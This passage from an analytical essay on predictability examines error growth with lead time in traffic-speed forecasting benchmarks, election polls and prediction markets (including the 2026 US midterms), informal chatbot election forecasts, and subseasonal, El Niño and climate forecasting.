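"No change" is slightly better than the historical average half an hour ahead but much worse an hour ahead. *A Global-Local Graph Attention Network for Traffic Forecasting* (2026) reports the same reversal for older statistical methods. In PEMS-BAY, a similar dataset from the San Francisco Bay Area, "no change" has an error of 2.17 an hour ahead, still lower than the average's 2.63. So how far ahead even the simplest forecast is useful depends on the roads.

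The best models beat both baselines at all three lead times, but their advantage over the historical average shrinks as the lead time grows. ST-GFM's error is 39% lower than the historical average's at 15 minutes and 26% lower at an hour. DCRNN's was only 14% lower at an hour. Judging by the published figures, ST-GFM is about as accurate an hour ahead as DCRNN was half an hour ahead.

That would mean the horizon had doubled in nine years, but some of the improvement did not come from better models. Two older models were retrained for the ST-GFM paper using its data preparation and scoring, and their errors an hour ahead were about 4 to 8% lower than the published ones. DCRNN was not retrained. The fairest comparison in the table is therefore between ST-GFM and the retrained STAEformer. The two are level at 15 minutes, and ST-GFM is 2% better at 30 minutes and 3.5% better at an hour. By interpolation,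 ST-GFM's forecast for an hour ahead is as accurate as STAEformer's for about 50 minutes.

On METR-LA, the better model had its largest advantage at the longest lead time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an hour is close to the limit of prediction. On PEMS-BAY, its advantage was about the same at every lead time, between 13 and 15%.

### A limit of the roads, the detectors or the benchmark?

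The top results for METR-LA are now close together. For forecasts an hour ahead, the gap between TITAN and ST-GFM is about as large as the uncertainty from retraining ST-GFM with different random starting values. Very different methods also get similar results on other data. *LTV-CTDNet* (2026) tests how well models predict, 15 minutes ahead, the number of vehicles making each turn at junctions. A Transformer, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and Chronos-2 (a general forecasting model) have errors within half a percent of one another. The paper's own model, which has the structure of the junctions built in, does about 2% better than the Transformer.

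Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, found that much simpler methods are also competitive. They forecast each detector separately, using a linear formula based on its last twelve readings and the time of day. When carefully tuned, these formulas substantially narrowed the gap to graph networks on METR-LA and five other traffic datasets. If linear formulas and large networks perform fairly similarly, there may be little left to extract from the readings.

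Agreement between models is weak evidence of a limit, however. *ST-GFM* lists six models with errors between 3.34 and 3.40 when forecasting an hour ahead on METR-LA, but three others have lower errors, between 3.08 and 3.19.

The missing information might lie in older readings from the same detectors. Two of the six models, STEP and STD-MAE, also learn from a much longer history than the last hour. They did no better than STAEformer at forecasting an hour ahead on METR-LA but were about 5% better on PEMS-BAY, so older readings seem to help only on some roads.

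Different data might help more. The standard task provides past speeds and the time, but no crash reports or weather data. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists weather, planned events and unusual disruptions among the problems researchers are still working on. *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) is one attempt to include incidents in the models.

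The benchmark also has faults. According to the survey, researchers test on a handful of regional networks, so models may be adapting to those networks without getting better at predicting traffic in general. For example, the model in *SIMBAD* (2026), designed for irregular traffic, does very well on other Californian datasets but relatively poorly on METR-LA. Missing readings also appear in the data as zeros, which researchers leave out of the scores, so they would also leave out any real standstill that a detector recorded as zero.

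The usual score also gives forecasters no credit for knowing about small risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a crash will cut the speed from 60 to 20. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is 60, and it would still be 60 if the chance were 1%. A forecaster who can tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk therefore gets the same score as one who cannot. The Brier score would reward the better forecaster, but it requires forecasters to give probabilities.

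These results don't show that traffic forecasts have reached the limit of predictability. A plateau on METR-LA would mainly show how well a model can predict using an hour of speed readings from 207 detectors in the spring of 2012. The benchmark also can't show how far ahead good models can usefully predict, because it usually tests forecasts only up to an hour ahead, when those models are still much more accurate than the historical average.

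### Arrival times in service

A map service has to forecast the traffic speed on each road for when the car will reach it. On a 40-minute trip, the last stretch needs a forecast nearly 40 minutes ahead. The forecast can also change the traffic if many drivers change their route because of it.

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph network that Google put into service. In cities like Sydney, the network produced more than 40% fewer bad arrival estimates than the previous system. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because the trips were real and the old system was already good enough for Google to use.

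The typical error may have fallen by much less than 40%, though. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and an estimate counts as bad if it is off by more than two standard deviations, so about 4.6% of estimates are bad. Shrinking every error by just over 9%, with the cutoff unchanged, would reduce that share to 2.7%, a cut of 40%. A 9% reduction in error would be in line with the benchmark results. Users would still benefit, since they care most about large errors, such as those that make them miss a train.

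The 40% figure compares two complete systems, so it does not show how much new data could improve the forecasts. In principle, a map service has information that road detectors lack, because each request for directions suggests where a car will be in half an hour. With enough requests, a forecaster could see a surge in demand before it reached the motorway. This improvement would come from better observations, which reasoning about past speeds could not fully replace.

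### Errors that better inference could remove

A few large misses make up much of the error in traffic forecasts. For forecasts an hour ahead, ST-GFM's average absolute error is 3.10, but its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 6.30. If the errors followed a bell curve, the root-mean-square error would be only about 1.25 times the average absolute error. Errors of 2 in 96% of cases and 30 in the other 4%, for example, would produce both figures. The rare misses would then account for 38% of the absolute error and 90% of the squared error. According to the ST-GFM paper, the largest errors in motorway speeds mostly come from rare drops caused by incidents.

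Better inference can reduce even these errors. For forecasts an hour ahead, T-Graphormer's root-mean-square error was 6.12, 19% lower than DCRNN's 7.59, while its average absolute error was only 11% lower. This may be because a model can learn to detect a crash from the first slow readings and predict how the queue will spread. A crash report would let it do so sooner.

But no forecaster can predict the effects of a crash before there is any sign of it. Suppose a crash slows traffic at some detector for 90 minutes, and the forecaster learns of it immediately and predicts its effects perfectly. Forecasts made 15 minutes ahead would be right for 75 of the 90 minutes, those made 30 minutes ahead for 60, and those made an hour ahead for 30. Forecasts made 90 minutes ahead would miss the whole slowdown. A more intelligent forecaster could better estimate how likely a crash is on a wet Friday evening,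 but it could not predict exactly when and where one would happen.

Breakdowns in heavy traffic are a less clear case, because some of the causes already exist in the gaps between cars and the habits of their drivers. Detectors that average speeds over five minutes miss most of this. Cameras or connected cars could record it, and a capable forecaster might then predict a particular jam where today's models can only give a probability. The warning would probably be short. On the circular track, where all the cars were in view and nothing outside could interfere, steady driving turned into a jam in about ten minutes.

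## Election forecasts, polls and the limits of more data

Election forecasters cannot observe votes before election day the way a road detector records passing cars. They have to infer the result from the state of the country, what people tell pollsters, and what gamblers are willing to bet.

### Fundamentals, polls and markets

Political scientists call the slow-changing background conditions of an election its fundamentals. These include historical voting patterns, approval ratings and economic indicators, according to *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024). In the United States, the president's party tends to do better when the economy is strong. Erikson and Wlezien use an index of leading economic indicators in *Forecasting the 2020 Presidential Election*. The index's growth up to the spring of an election year strongly predicts the presidential vote in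 November.

Forecasters can use equations based on fundamentals to predict an election months ahead. In *Election Forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien count eleven teams that did this for the 2016 presidential election, between 60 and 246 days ahead.

A poll usually asks people how they would vote if the election were today. It measures present opinion, so it misses any later change. Many forecasting models combine polls with fundamentals and update their forecasts as new polls appear.

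In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 70 cents, the price implies that the candidate has about a 70% chance of winning. Traders can read the polls and the models, so prices partly reflect information already in them. According to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), critics say that speculation, thin trading and a few large bets can distort the odds.

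### How accuracy changes with lead time

Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged the polls available for each day and compared each party's average poll share with its share of the vote. The average error was close to 4 percentage points between 150 and 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and just under 2 points the day before.

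Presidential elections are harder to predict far ahead than legislative ones. The error 200 days before the vote was 5.9 points for presidential elections and 3.3 for legislative, though most of the gap had closed by election day. Jennings and his co-authors suggest that voters in legislative elections rely more on party loyalties, which last longer than opinions about a candidate.

These figures allow a rough test of the two laws of error growth from the theory of prediction. Suppose the error is 2 points on the eve of the election and 3 points 50 days before it. At 175 days, the error would be about 8 points if it grew exponentially, or about 4.6 if independent shocks kept moving opinion at random. The actual figure is close to 4, so elections look much more like the random case. The error grows even a little more slowly than random shocks would imply, perhaps because some movements in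 the polls later reverse.

A forecaster who expects such reversals can do better than the raw polls. Jennings and colleagues fitted an equation to past elections:

vote share = a + b × poll share

If early leads have typically shrunk by half, *b* is about 0.5 and the equation halves the lead in the current polls. They then asked how early a forecast could be made without being clearly worse than one made on the eve of the election. The table gives their results for US presidential elections from 1952 to 2012.

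| Extra error allowed | Raw polls | Polls adjusted by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 days | 48 days |
| 0.5 points | 14 days | 86 days |
| 1 point | 19 days | More than 200 days |
| 2 points | 89 days | More than 200 days |

The adjustment adds weeks or months without any new interviews, but the table makes it look better than it is. The two columns use different measures of error, the average absolute error for raw polls and the root-mean-square error for adjusted ones. The researchers also measured the equation's error on the same elections they had used to fit it. There were only 16 of those elections, so a real loss of accuracy could easily go undetected.

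Raw polls can do worse than a simple baseline. In those 16 elections, a forecaster who always predicted an even split between the two main candidates would have been off by about 4.5 points on average. About four months before the vote, the raw polls were off by more than 5 points, so taken at face value they had no skill. They still contained information about the result, but a forecaster had to know how far to discount them.

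### Volatile polls and predictable results

Michael Dukakis led the 1988 US presidential polls by 17 points at one stage but lost the election by 8. In *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, Gelman and King use this example to introduce the paradox that polls swing wildly during a campaign, yet political scientists can predict the result from information available months earlier. Gelman and King (1993) report in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable* that these early predictions come within a few percentage points of the popular vote.

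Their explanation is that people answer pollsters before they have thought much about the choice. During the campaign, voters learn where the candidates stand, and they eventually decide using that information and simple cues such as party and ideology. The campaign therefore tends to bring voters back to the choice their circumstances already made likely. Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011) tested this with individual answers from several presidential campaigns and found that fundamentals predict voting intentions better as the campaign goes on. This fits a return to the fundamentals better than a random walk.

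If this is right, a forecaster in June should give June's polls less weight than most people do. The weather networks trained on coarse data improved in a similar way, by leaving out fast-changing detail that is of little use for predicting the longer term.

However, a forecast that is off by a few percentage points can be wrong about the winner of a close race, and Gelman and King make an exception for very close elections. In six of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, fewer than five points separated the two main candidates in the popular vote. An error of 2.5 points in each candidate's share, in opposite directions, is enough to reverse a lead of that size.

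### Why more answers may not help

Even in the final week before an election, when opinion has little time left to change, polls miss by more than random sampling can explain. In the 16 countries where Jennings and Wlezien knew the sample sizes, sampling alone should have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8. If sampling error and the other errors are independent and follow bell curves, sampling accounts for only about 15% of the squared error, and an unlimited number of interviews would have reduced the average error from 1.8 points to about 1.7.

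The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only the sampling part. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) recommends a measure that includes bias as well:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

A random sample of 1,000 people in an evenly split electorate has a typical sampling error of 1.6 points. If the poll also has a bias of 2.5 points, its total error is typically 3.0 points. A hundred times as many interviews would cut the sampling error to 0.16 points but the total error only to 2.5.

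Bias often comes from who agrees to answer. A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the size of the resulting error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the electorate that answers the poll, and σ measures how divided the electorate is, equal to 0.5 if it splits evenly. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between answering the poll and supporting a given candidate. In a truly random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance.

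Suppose 1% of an electorate of 230 million, or 2.3 million people, answer a poll, and ρ is only 0.005. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 400 people. The usual formula for 2.3 million answers would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point, so a pollster who relied on it would be far too confident in the estimate.

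A small difference in response rates can produce this correlation. If the electorate is evenly split and 1.05% of one candidate's supporters answer but only 0.95% of the other's, the poll shows a lead of 52.5 to 47.5. Multiplying both response rates by ten does not change the result, because the ratio between them stays the same. If the imbalance reverses the following week, the lead swings by ten points although nobody has changed their mind. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) notes that supporters of a candidate with low support may be less likely to respond, so such swings are a real possibility.

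Combining polls from different companies helps only if their errors differ. The companies have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and according to *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025), the resulting errors often remain after forecasters average the polls. It cites Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018), who found in historical US data that polls of the same election shared a bias.

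Pollsters reduce bias by weighting. If too few young people answer, each young person's answer counts for more. Pollsters can weight by age, education or past vote, but this works only if the people in each group who answer would vote like those who don't. It also depends on guessing the make-up of the electorate before the election.

Weighting has probably kept polls from becoming less accurate as response rates fell. About two decades before Jennings and Wlezien wrote, more than a third of the people pollsters approached took part. By the time they wrote, 9% did. Yet final-week polls missed by an average of 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points after 2000. In eleven countries with regular polling since 1977, the error fell by about 0.8 points over four decades. Pollsters had more polls to average and better methods in that time, but made no gain comparable to that in weather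 forecasting, where better methods were applied to a growing number of measurements.

### The polls of 2024 and 2026

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The polls had pointed to this result but underestimated the size of the victory. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares final polls with nearly complete counts in 27 races for governor or the Senate. On average, the polls understated the Democrat's lead by about 4 points, and the error reached 8.9 points in both the Senate and governor's races in Texas. In the national House vote, polls gave the Democrats a lead of nearly 9 points, and they won by almost 14.

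According to Pew Research Center, an average error of 4 to 5 points in a candidate's lead is a little larger than the state polling errors in the 2024 presidential and Senate races, and about the same as those in that year's races for governor. An error of 4 points in the lead is about 2 points in each candidate's share, close to the 2.3 points that Jennings and Wlezien give as the historical average for large parties. So the polls of 2026 were about as accurate as election polls usually are.

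The errors were plainly not independent. The polls were too low for the Democrat in 26 of the 27 races, every race except the Pennsylvania governor's. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the other races, the chance of such a one-sided result would have been about one in 2.4 million.

Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026) lists the polling errors in 12 Senate races, which ranged from 1 point in Kansas to 9 in Georgia, North Carolina and Texas and averaged 4.75. The root-mean-square error calculated from these errors is 5.5 points. Adding 4.75 points to every Democratic lead would have cut it to 2.8, so the error common to all the races makes up three-quarters of the squared error.

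Nobody could have known that number beforehand, and earlier elections would have been a poor guide. In 2020 the state polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about as much as they understated the Democrats' in 2026. Fisher (2026) points out in *US midterms 2026* that the 2020 House polls were wrong in the same direction, giving the Democrats a lead of around 7 points when the result was 3. A forecaster who adjusted the 2026 polls by taking 4 points off each Democratic lead would have doubled the average error to about 8 points. Weather forecasters can subtract a model's typical errors because the same errors recur at the same place and season, but the error shared by polls can change direction from one election to another.

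Some pollsters did much better than others. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares the final polls of five organizations in six close Senate races. The New York Times and Siena missed the final lead by 2.1 points on average, and Emerson missed by 7.15, although Emerson polled only four of the six races. One national House poll was also close to the result. *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Strength In Numbers, 2026) reports that Strength In Numbers' own poll, about two weeks before the vote, had the Democrats ahead by 12 points among likely voters.

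Pollsters could therefore get much closer to the truth than the average poll did. But six races with a shared error are little more than one test of a pollster's methods. A method that favours Democrats by a few points more than other methods do would do well in 2026 and badly in a year like 2020.

### Models and markets in 2026

The statistician G. Elliott Morris runs Strength In Numbers and the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne. After the election, Morris (2026) compared FiftyPlusOne's forecasts with those of competitors in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. The table shows the chance of a Democratic majority that each forecaster gave on the eve of the election.

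| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist (model) | 92–93% | About 50% |

For the Senate, Silver Bulletin had the best Brier score at 0.032, followed by FiftyPlusOne at 0.043, Polymarket at 0.056 and Kalshi at 0.060. Because only one outcome was scored, the ranking depends only on how high a probability each forecaster gave to a Democratic Senate, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten all four.

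The models were less accurate about the size of the victory. FiftyPlusOne's middle forecast was 53 Democratic seats in the Senate, and the Democrats won 56. Its middle forecast for the House was roughly 240 seats, while early counts and projections pointed to 255 to 260. One would expect such errors from models that rely on polls with a shared bias.

The Senate result was much harder to predict further ahead. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an average chance of 57% from late May to election day, compared with 52% on Polymarket and 51% on Kalshi. Most of the model's final confidence came late in the campaign.

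Morris also points out that his Senate forecast beat both markets on all 95 days from 1 August. These were not 95 separate tests, because every day's forecast was judged against the same election result. FiftyPlusOne was more optimistic about the Democrats than the markets throughout, so it would have lost to them on all 95 days if the Republicans had held the Senate. The markets had a slight advantage in forecasts of individual House races for much of the summer.

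Prediction markets gained their reputation for detecting what polls miss largely in 2024, when they favoured Donald Trump more than the polls did. In 2026 they again "largely outperformed" late polls at identifying winners in several key races, according to *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026). But they also gave the Republican a 70% chance in South Carolina's Senate race on the afternoon of the vote, and the Democrat won. The final poll average had the Republican ahead by only one point, so the markets had favoured the losing candidate more strongly than the polls had.

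### How many elections it takes to prove skill

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that no reliable data support forecasters' claims of superior skill, because there are so few elections to judge them by. Counting each state separately gives more results but does not solve the problem. They note that a forecaster can do better on the average state but worse on the national result, since a few large, close states decide who becomes president.

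Evidence about which forecaster is better builds up slowly. Suppose the favourite's true chance in every election is 75%, and one forecaster always gives 75% while a rival always gives 65%. The better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.06 when the favourite wins and higher by 0.14 when the favourite loses. The average advantage is 0.01 per election, with a standard deviation of 0.087. It takes about 300 elections for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, which is 1,200 years of presidential elections held every four years.

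A larger difference in ability would show up sooner. Comparing forecasters on vote shares, which carry more information than a win or a loss, also helps, as does including forecasts for many countries. But a modest improvement in long-range forecasts of one country's elections could take generations to demonstrate.

### Chatbots and simulated voters

Language models could in principle replace some polling interviews. A researcher describes a voter to a model, for instance a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who voted for Trump in 2024, and asks how that person would vote. Repeating this for thousands of descriptions produces a simulated poll.

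A simulated poll saves the cost of interviews but can still be biased. Its answers come from the model's training data and whatever the researcher adds to the description of each voter, so simulating ten million voters adds no information about this year's electorate beyond what those sources contain. If the model is wrong about nurses in Ohio, it will be wrong about all the simulated ones in the same way. Simulation could still help researchers make better use of existing polls, for example by estimating the views of groups too small to poll properly.

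Two informal experiments before the 2026 midterms tested whether chatbots could name the winners. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said* describes how Claude and ChatGPT wrote scenes from a television drama in which a newsreader announces the result of a real race. Each chatbot wrote some scenes given only the candidates and the date, and others given a summary of polls and campaign money. A candidate's estimated chance of winning was the share of scenes in which that candidate won.

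Without the polls, both chatbots usually predicted that Republicans would win the Senate seats in Texas, Ohio and Kansas, as they had for years. The Democrats won all three. In Texas, the summary reversed the forecast, and the Democrat won in all 24 scenes with a clear result. Rational Ground's model gave him only a 65% chance, so the chatbots were far more certain than the polls justified.

In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) got a similar result from ten chatbots two weeks before the vote. After reading polls, betting odds and Wheeler's own model, all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without these sources, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate.

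Access to polls clearly improved the chatbots' answers, but neither experiment shows that the chatbots predicted better than the polls alone, because picking whoever led in the polls would have given much the same answers. A better test would be to have chatbots predict vote shares. In 2026, a chatbot that improved on the polls would have predicted larger Democratic leads than the polls showed. It would also have to predict smaller leads in a year when the polls overstated them.

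### What a better forecaster could find out

Pollsters can largely know in advance who will vote, since many people vote in every election and others almost never do. They estimate turnout with models of likely voters, which may have contributed to the polling errors of 2026. Pew Research Center reports that Democrats were keener to vote and also more likely to answer polls. Their greater willingness to answer should, on its own, have made the polls overstate Democratic support, but the polls understated it. The weighting may have overcorrected, or the turnout models may have assumed an electorate too much like that of 2024. Pew considers it too early to say, because data on who voted take time to compile.

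Better inference might have helped here. In the Strength In Numbers poll, Democrats led by 14 points among people who said they would definitely vote and by 12 among likely voters. The final margin was 13 to 14 points. The pollster already had the useful data, though it is easier to pick out the right subgroup after the election than before.

Undecided voters are a harder problem. If a poll has one candidate at 46%, another at 44% and 10% undecided, splitting the undecided evenly gives the first candidate a win by 51 to 49. If they split seven to three for the second candidate, the second candidate wins by the same margin. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) finds, from four US presidential elections, that dividing these voters evenly or in proportion to existing support is inadequate. Gelman and King's account implies that a forecaster could often guess an undecided person's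 choice from their party and ideology before they make it. But some people are truly undecided, and asking them questions in June won't reveal what they will think in November.

Later events can change the minds of voters who had already decided. Jennings and colleagues recount that support for the Labour Party rose by almost twenty points during Britain's 2017 election campaign. A year before the 2024 US election, a poll showed Trump leading Biden in five important states. LSE's *The latest poll showing Trump leading Biden is too far out* (2023) dismissed it as having little predictive value. Trump did win, but against Kamala Harris, because Biden withdrew in July.

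The historical pattern behind a forecast can fail for the same reason. Fisher notes that between 1954 and 2026 the Democrats won the House in every midterm election under a Republican president except that of 2002. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably explain that exception. A forecaster in August 2001 could have known the pattern and still been wrong about the election fifteen months later.

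The poll errors give a rough idea of how much perfect knowledge of present opinion would improve forecasts. Suppose the 2-point error on the eve of the election comes from mismeasuring the electorate, and the rest of the error at longer lead times comes from later changes in opinion that are independent of that mismeasurement. Perfect measurement would then cut the error at 50 days from 3 points to about 2.2, but at 175 days only from 4 points to about 3.5. Any further gain that far ahead would have to come from predicting how opinion will change, which fundamentals partly allow, or from anticipating the events that change it.

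## Coarse and fine predictions compared

Forecasters can often predict the national vote to within a few points months before an election, although they cannot say what a particular undecided voter will do. Similarly, we can predict a year ahead that February in London will be colder than July, but not whether it will rain there on 12 February. If such coarse predictions were always possible, the limits on predicting details would matter little to an agent that cares only about the large-scale result.

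### What averaging removes

Suppose a forecaster predicts *n* items. The error for each has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The error of the average then has variance

σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

This is the sum of the covariances of all *n*² pairs of errors, divided by *n*². The *n* pairs that pair an error with itself each contribute σ² to the sum, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) pairs each contribute *r*σ².

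With 10,000 independent items, *r* is zero and the variance falls 10,000-fold, so the typical error, its square root, falls a hundredfold. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, which is far too weak to notice between any two items, the typical error falls only about tenfold. Adding millions more items would hardly help, because the typical error cannot fall below √*r* times its original size, which here is a tenth.

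A smaller error does not always mean more skill, because averaging also reduces the baseline's error. A forecast of 50% heads in 10,000 coin tosses is usually right to within about half a percentage point, but it has no skill because it is the baseline forecast. Averaging adds skill when the items share an influence that the forecaster can predict. Suppose a predictable influence shifts a whole week's temperatures and has a variance of 1, while unpredictable daily weather has a variance of 9. The best forecast for a single day then has a skill of 0.1. If the daily weather is independent from one day to the next, averaging over the week reduces its variance to 9/7 and raises the skill to 0.44. Real weather persists across days, so a week may contain only as much independent variation as two separate days, which would lower the skill to 0.18.

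### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, asks whether anyone could predict that next winter will be colder than normal when nobody can predict its daily weather. How far ahead daily weather can be predicted depends on how fast small errors grow, while the limit for a winter's average depends on how slowly large errors reach their maximum size. A model that gets the growth of small errors right may still get the growth of large ones wrong.

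Something has to limit the large errors, and Lorenz's main example is the sea's surface temperature, which affects the weather but changes more slowly. If winters with a warm Pacific differ on average from other winters, a forecaster who sees a warm Pacific can predict the average of those winters instead of the average of all winters. This works for as long as the forecaster can predict the sea temperature, and assuming it won't change may be good enough. The hard part is finding out how the two groups differ, because winters vary so much for other reasons that small samples mislead.

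Lorenz's first kind of predictability is about what will happen and when. It includes forecasts based on the present state of the sea, since the sea is part of the system and forecasters can observe it. The second kind is about how the statistics of the weather respond to a given condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide, regardless of the order in which events occur. This becomes a forecast for the next century only when someone also predicts that carbon dioxide will double.

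Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, use "first kind" more narrowly, for skill that comes from the atmosphere's starting state. Meteorologists who use this narrower definition often treat the sea as a slowly changing outside condition. Lorenz also allows for this, since a researcher can fix the sea temperature in a model and study the resulting weather.

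Averages over longer periods may be predictable further ahead. Lorenz suggests, purely as an illustration, that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. The horizon is still finite, because the average of a series that never repeats does not repeat either.

### From thunderstorms to climate

The table gives rough horizons for weather forecasts, from the most detailed to the least.

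| Forecast | Useful for about | Main source of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Rain from thunderstorms | 1 to 2 days | Present state of the air in the region |
| Daily highs, lows and fronts | 10 days | Present state of the whole atmosphere |
| Weekly temperature and rainfall | 3 to 4 weeks, with little skill | Remains of the starting state, plus slow patterns in the tropics, the stratosphere and the sea |
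| El Niño | 1 to 2 years in retrospective tests | Slow changes in the tropical Pacific |
| Climate | Decades, given the greenhouse gases | Outside conditions |

Meteorologists call the period from two to six weeks ahead the "predictability desert". By then the atmosphere's starting state has lost most of its influence, and the slowly changing conditions that help with seasonal forecasts do not yet add much skill, as Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIFS-SUBS*. They score weekly averages because daily variation is large compared with what anyone can predict.

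The best entry in the first two rounds of ECMWF's AI Weather Quest was MicroDuet, from a team that included Microsoft and MIT. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) put its skill for rainfall in autumn 2025 at 0.06 to 0.07, which is small. A forecaster who changed the chances of the five bands from 20% each to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, sometimes favouring the wet end and sometimes the dry end, would score 0.08 if events occurred as often as those percentages imply.

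Even so, MicroDuet's rainfall forecasts had two to three times the skill of a combination of six weather services' physics-based models. Each of the six did worse than climatology on its own. MicroDuet starts from ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, including a version already corrected by a neural network. It then removes the forecasts' typical errors for that place and time of year, and blends in recent weather and the long-run average. In tests on 2016 to 2024, the same method took raw temperature and pressure forecasts that were worse than climatology and made them better than it, so the raw forecasts contained useful information that their biases had hidden. ECMWF's standard correction already recovers much of that information. For temperature, the standard correction reaches a skill of 0.07 to 0.10, and MicroDuet's method raises this by about a third.

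Judah Cohen, an MIT climate scientist who helped develop the method, calls its accuracy "modest" in CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*. The method can predict that a week is likely to be colder or wetter than normal, but not whether it will snow on the Tuesday.

Models that use AI alone have gained less at this range. Talib and colleagues find that the best of them improved significantly on ECMWF's physics-based model mainly for rainfall. AIFS-SUBS, a version of ECMWF's neural network built for these lead times, performs about as well as the physics-based model at three and four weeks. Its clearest advantage is in forecasting the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics over a month or two. Schloer and colleagues report that AIFS-SUBS gives useful forecasts of the oscillation's cloud pattern for 33 days, compared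 with 25 for the physics-based model, but they caution that their five test years contain few independent episodes.

Monthly forecasts do best when a slowly changing influence on the weather is strong. ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 1 Summary of Results* (2026) reports particularly strong skill during the current event in the El Niño cycle and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. More models have also beaten climatology as the contest has gone on, according to ECMWF (2026), but some of that rise may come from weather that was easier to predict. The ranking has also changed, and ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three other teams as the top scorers for March to May 2026.

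### El Niño and the climate

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and shifts weather patterns around the world. Forecasters usually track it with the Niño-3.4 index, the average sea temperature of one large area. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) presents a neural network whose anomaly correlation stays above 0.5 for 16 to 20 months in its main tests, and for 11 to 18 months when the researchers hold back 24 years of data at a time. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports 26 months for another network over 1980 to 2021, though with less skill after 2000.

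These figures come from retrospective forecasts over a period with only a few large El Niños. A correlation of 0.5 is also a low threshold, since a forecast that just reaches it removes at most a quarter of the baseline's squared error. Skill tends to drop when a forecast runs through the northern spring, a drop researchers call the spring predictability barrier.

More elaborate inference may add little here. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) uses only past monthly values of the index and finds that including its recent history matters more than making the model more complex. That result applies only to forecasts from a single series of numbers, and a more complex model may still help when the data are maps of the whole ocean.

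Climate projections rely on Lorenz's second kind of predictability. They estimate how the statistics of the weather will change as greenhouse gases and other conditions change. A neural network has trouble learning this from the archive because no period in the archive had the conditions expected later this century. Beucler and colleagues describe a test in which AI models simulated the atmosphere of 1979 to 2024 from the observed sea temperatures. Several reproduced its main features, but some underestimated the warming, and the models' results differed from one another when researchers raised sea temperatures everywhere by the same amount. Physics-based models also give different estimates of how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes. A climate projection can therefore be useful decades ahead despite a large error.

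### The signal-to-noise paradox

The North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure between the regions around Iceland and the Azores, strongly influences European winters. According to *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019), for many years seasonal models had no significant skill at predicting it, and many scientists thought that nobody could predict it a season ahead. Later ensembles predicted it better than their own spread implied was possible.

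If a model were perfect, the real winter would be like one more member of its ensemble. The ensemble average should then match the real winter about as well as it matches any single member. Researchers check this with the ratio of predictable components:

RPC = (correlation of the average with reality) ÷ (correlation of the average with a member)

A perfect model has a ratio of 1. If the correlation were 0.6 with the real atmosphere and 0.3 with the model's own simulations, the ratio would be 2. The model would then predict the real atmosphere better than it predicts itself, which is called the signal-to-noise paradox.

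The paradox matters because meteorologists estimate the limits of prediction by comparing model runs with one another. For a seasonal average affected by the paradox, that method would make the real world look less predictable than it is. This is probably because each run contains the right signal but too little of it relative to the random variation. Averaging more runs can make the signal clearer. If the signal makes up 4% of the variance in each run, the average of 10 runs has a correlation of 0.54 with the signal, and the average of 100 has a correlation of 0.90. That improvement would require only more computation. Schloer and colleagues suggest ensembles of about 1,000 runs, since their network uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based model.

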